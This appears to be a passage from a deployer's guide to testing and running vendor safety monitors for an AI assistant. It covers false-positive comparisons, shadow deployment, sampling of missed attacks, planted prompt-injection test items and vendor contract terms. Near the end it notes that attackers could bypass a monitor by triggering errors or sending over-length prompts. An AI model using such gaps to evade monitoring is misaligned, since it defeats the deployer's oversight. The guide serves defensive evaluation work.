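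The agency's own monitor, LionGuard 2, had the highest score on Singlish, 88.1, but scored only 66.6 on Tamil. Its developers also defined the categories of harm, which may have helped it. Stronger evidence comes from a separate experiment in which the team trained the same kind of classifier on different data. It averaged 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets.

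A translated English test set is a poor substitute for local messages. When Tan and colleagues added machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to their training data, the scores fell, perhaps because the translations had lost some of the offensiveness. An English filter may also flag innocent words in other languages, such as Sendín's example of the Dutch "hoe", which means "how".

Vendors sometimes acknowledge these limits. Microsoft lists eight languages, not including Dutch, in which it trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It says that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing in all cases.

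### Compare candidates at the same false-positive rate

Vendors choose different default settings, so comparing monitors at their defaults partly measures how cautious each vendor is. In ML6's test, Cisco's monitor clearly did better than Google's, because it caught almost as many attacks with far fewer false alarms. But Amazon's monitor caught the fewest attacks and raised the fewest false alarms. It might be a weaker monitor, or Amazon might have set it to flag less.

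The shop can separate the two by adjusting each monitor to the same false-positive rate. It first decides how many false alarms it can handle. At a rate of 0.5%, 100,000 harmless messages would produce 500 false alarms, or a little over eight hours of work at one minute each. The shop then runs 2,000 harmless messages through each monitor and finds the threshold at which the monitor flags ten of them. Finally, it runs the same attacks through every monitor at those thresholds.

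Suppose that Larkfield Screen, the fictional vendor's monitor, catches 94% of attacks and flags 4% of harmless messages at its default setting, while a rival catches 88% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless messages. When the shop raises Larkfield Screen's threshold until it also flags 0.5% of harmless messages, it catches 79% of attacks. The rival is the better choice for this shop, although Larkfield could truthfully advertise the higher detection rate.

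With ten false alarms in 2,000 messages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.9%, so the shop should check the winning monitor on new messages. If monitors return only a yes or no, or a few levels of severity, the shop can only compare the settings that come closest to its target.

Software can do most of this work. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI systems, describes a free tool called EvalHub that can score a monitor on any labelled set of prompts. One of its example evaluations took just under three minutes on a laptop.

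A deployer may still choose a monitor that misses more attacks because it is faster. Uber tested a model that let through 7% of a set of attacks, but chose one that let through 15%. The chosen model answered in 95 milliseconds instead of 150 and wrongly blocked slightly fewer honest users. Uber runs its monitor on every message and every reply, so it had good reason to care about delay. A shop that only needs to check refunds could wait longer for a more reliable verdict.

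### Run the monitor in parallel first

Before the monitor blocks anyone, the shop should run it on live traffic and only record its verdicts. Some products support this. According to *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, Microsoft's filters can label a message even when the customer has turned off blocking.

Parallel running finds false alarms that a test set misses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looked for suspiciously repetitive text in an agent's output. On its first day, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources of content shared, and it would have repeated the mistake every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor raised no flags for the next 26 days. This is good evidence that the fix worked, but a monitor that had stopped detecting anything would also have raised none.

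Simulated traffic is less useful for this purpose. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks unauthorized access to web data. The monitor blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests from a traffic generator, so its false-positive rate on such requests is probably below 0.22%. But a real browser session used parts of the website that the synthetic tests had left out, and a monitor could easily make mistakes there.

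Parallel running can't show how customers react to being blocked, because it doesn't block anyone. Uber therefore enforces a new policy on a limited share of traffic before switching fully. The shop could start by letting the monitor block messages in a random one-in-twenty sample and watch for complaints.

### Sample what the monitor lets through

Staff who read only the messages that the monitor flags can learn how many alerts were false, but not how many harmful messages the monitor missed. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages in a month, and the monitor flags 1,000, of which 400 are harmful. Staff would find the same 400 whether the monitor had missed 20 harmful messages or 2,000.

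To estimate the misses, staff can label a random sample of the 99,000 unflagged messages. If they read 3,000 and find 6 harmful ones, then:

missed ≈ 6 / 3,000 × 99,000 = 198

detection rate ≈ 400 / (400 + 198) = 67%

The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only six messages. The true number of misses could plausibly be from about 73 to 430, which puts the detection rate between 48% and 85%. This range is wide, but it rules out a claim of 95%. If staff read 12,000 messages and found 24 harmful ones, the range would narrow to 58–76%.

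A monitor's overall accuracy can hide how many harmful cases it misses. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments. It classified about 95% of them correctly because most were harmless, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

The shop can reduce the labelling by sorting the unflagged messages first. Suppose a second classifier marks 9,000 of them as slightly suspicious and the other 90,000 as ordinary. Staff read 1,500 from each group and find 23 harmful messages in the first and 1 in the second. They must scale up each group separately, which gives 23 / 1,500 × 9,000 = 138 and 1 / 1,500 × 90,000 = 60, again a total of 198. Pooling the two samples would give 24 / 3,000 × 99,000 = 792, four times as many.

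Wei and colleagues found that sorting of this kind could cut labelling by up to half. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, as long as people label a random sample from every group. Reading only the suspicious group would leave out anything both models missed.

Uber uses a similar check, in which a stronger model judges messages without seeing the monitor's verdict. Uber then sends the disagreements and a sample of the agreements for independent review. Pal and colleagues report that the monitor wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%. They warn against treating the share of messages blocked or the number of disagreements as an error rate.

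#### Planted test items for rare attacks

Prompt injections are too rare for a random sample to show how many the monitor misses, so the shop can plant its own. It can put them in reviews of a dummy product, for example, with the refund tool disconnected from real money. The planted injections should pass through the live application, because a failure may come from the shop's own software rather than the monitor.

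The shop needs two kinds of planted item. A fixed set, repeated every day, shows whether anything has changed. New items, written each month, show how well the monitor detects attacks that its vendor has not already seen in the shop's traffic.

### Outages, versions and thresholds

The shop must decide in advance what its software does when the monitor is down, takes too long or returns something unreadable. If the software lets the message through, an attacker can get past the monitor by causing an error. If it blocks the message, an outage at the vendor stops the shop's assistant. The sensible choice depends on the action. The assistant could keep answering questions about opening hours without a monitor, while refunds wait for a member of staff.

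The software also has to detect when the monitor fails. Microsoft advises customers to check the filter's result for errors, which suggests that a reply can look normal even when the filter failed to check it.

A deployer also needs a rule for very long messages. Uber's monitor rejects prompts above a length limit without evaluating them, and these make up 2.1% of its traffic. Letting such messages through would give attackers an easy way around the monitor, but blocking them might turn away more honest customers than the monitor's mistakes do.

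A hosted monitor can change without the deployer doing anything. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, a developer at LG reported that messages once blocked as highly violent now passed with a low rating, although LG had not changed its settings. The examples were harmless requests for news, so the new verdicts may have been an improvement. Microsoft's support staff resolved the case by suggesting filter settings, but nobody established in the public thread what had changed. Running the same set of test messages through the filter every day would at least have shown LG when the verdicts changed.

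Where possible, the shop should stay on one version of the monitor and test each new version in parallel before switching. This may not be enough if the vendor relies on another company's model. LionGuard 2, for example, uses a text-processing model from OpenAI, and Tan and colleagues say they may have to retrain and retest their monitor if OpenAI updates that model.

For each message, the log should record the verdict, the monitor's version, the threshold, the response time and what the shop's software did next. It doesn't need the full text of every message. Uber keeps only a sample of the content, removes or hides sensitive parts, limits who can read it and deletes it after a set period. Before deleting messages, the shop must draw the random sample of unflagged ones that it will label.

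Outside testers need these logs too. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) describes a test of an insurer's road-safety chatbot in which the tester saw only the final answers and had no details of the safeguards. Many apparent errors turned out to be refusals to answer, and the tester found it slow and difficult to work out why failures had happened.

Few people should be able to change a threshold. Customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform can assign a set of controls to a model by changing one property, so a single careless edit could weaken the monitor. Uber requires an independent person to review every policy before it goes live and keeps the previous version ready to restore. The shop could let whoever is on call make the monitor stricter during an attack, but require a second person's approval and a new test before anyone makes it more lenient.

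### What to ask the vendor for

Some of this requires the vendor's cooperation, so the shop should ask for it before signing. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Document or term | What the shop should look for |
|---|---|
| Certificate and its scope | The scope line covers the development of this monitor, and the certificate is still valid |
| Test set and date | Who wrote the attacks, in which languages, and which version and settings the vendor tested |
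| False-positive rate | A figure measured at the same settings as the detection rate, with a description of the harmless messages |
| Notice of model changes | 14 days' warning, including changes to thresholds and to suppliers' models; same-day notice of urgent fixes |
| Permission to test | The shop and anyone it hires may attack the monitor and share the results, and the vendor will not close their accounts |
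| Notice of incidents | Warning within two days of outages and of attacks that have worked on other customers |

Many vendors' standard terms forbid some kinds of testing, and deployers have few settled examples to cite in negotiations. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025), which covers a bank's part in the Singapore pilot, says that regulated industries would benefit from clearer precedents on matters such as access and data.

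A small deployer may not get everything it asks a vendor for, but it should insist on permission to test and notice of model changes. It can then measure the error rates itself and know when to measure them again. If a vendor refuses both, the deployer would do better to choose a guard model that it can download, test freely and keep unchanged until it decides to update.
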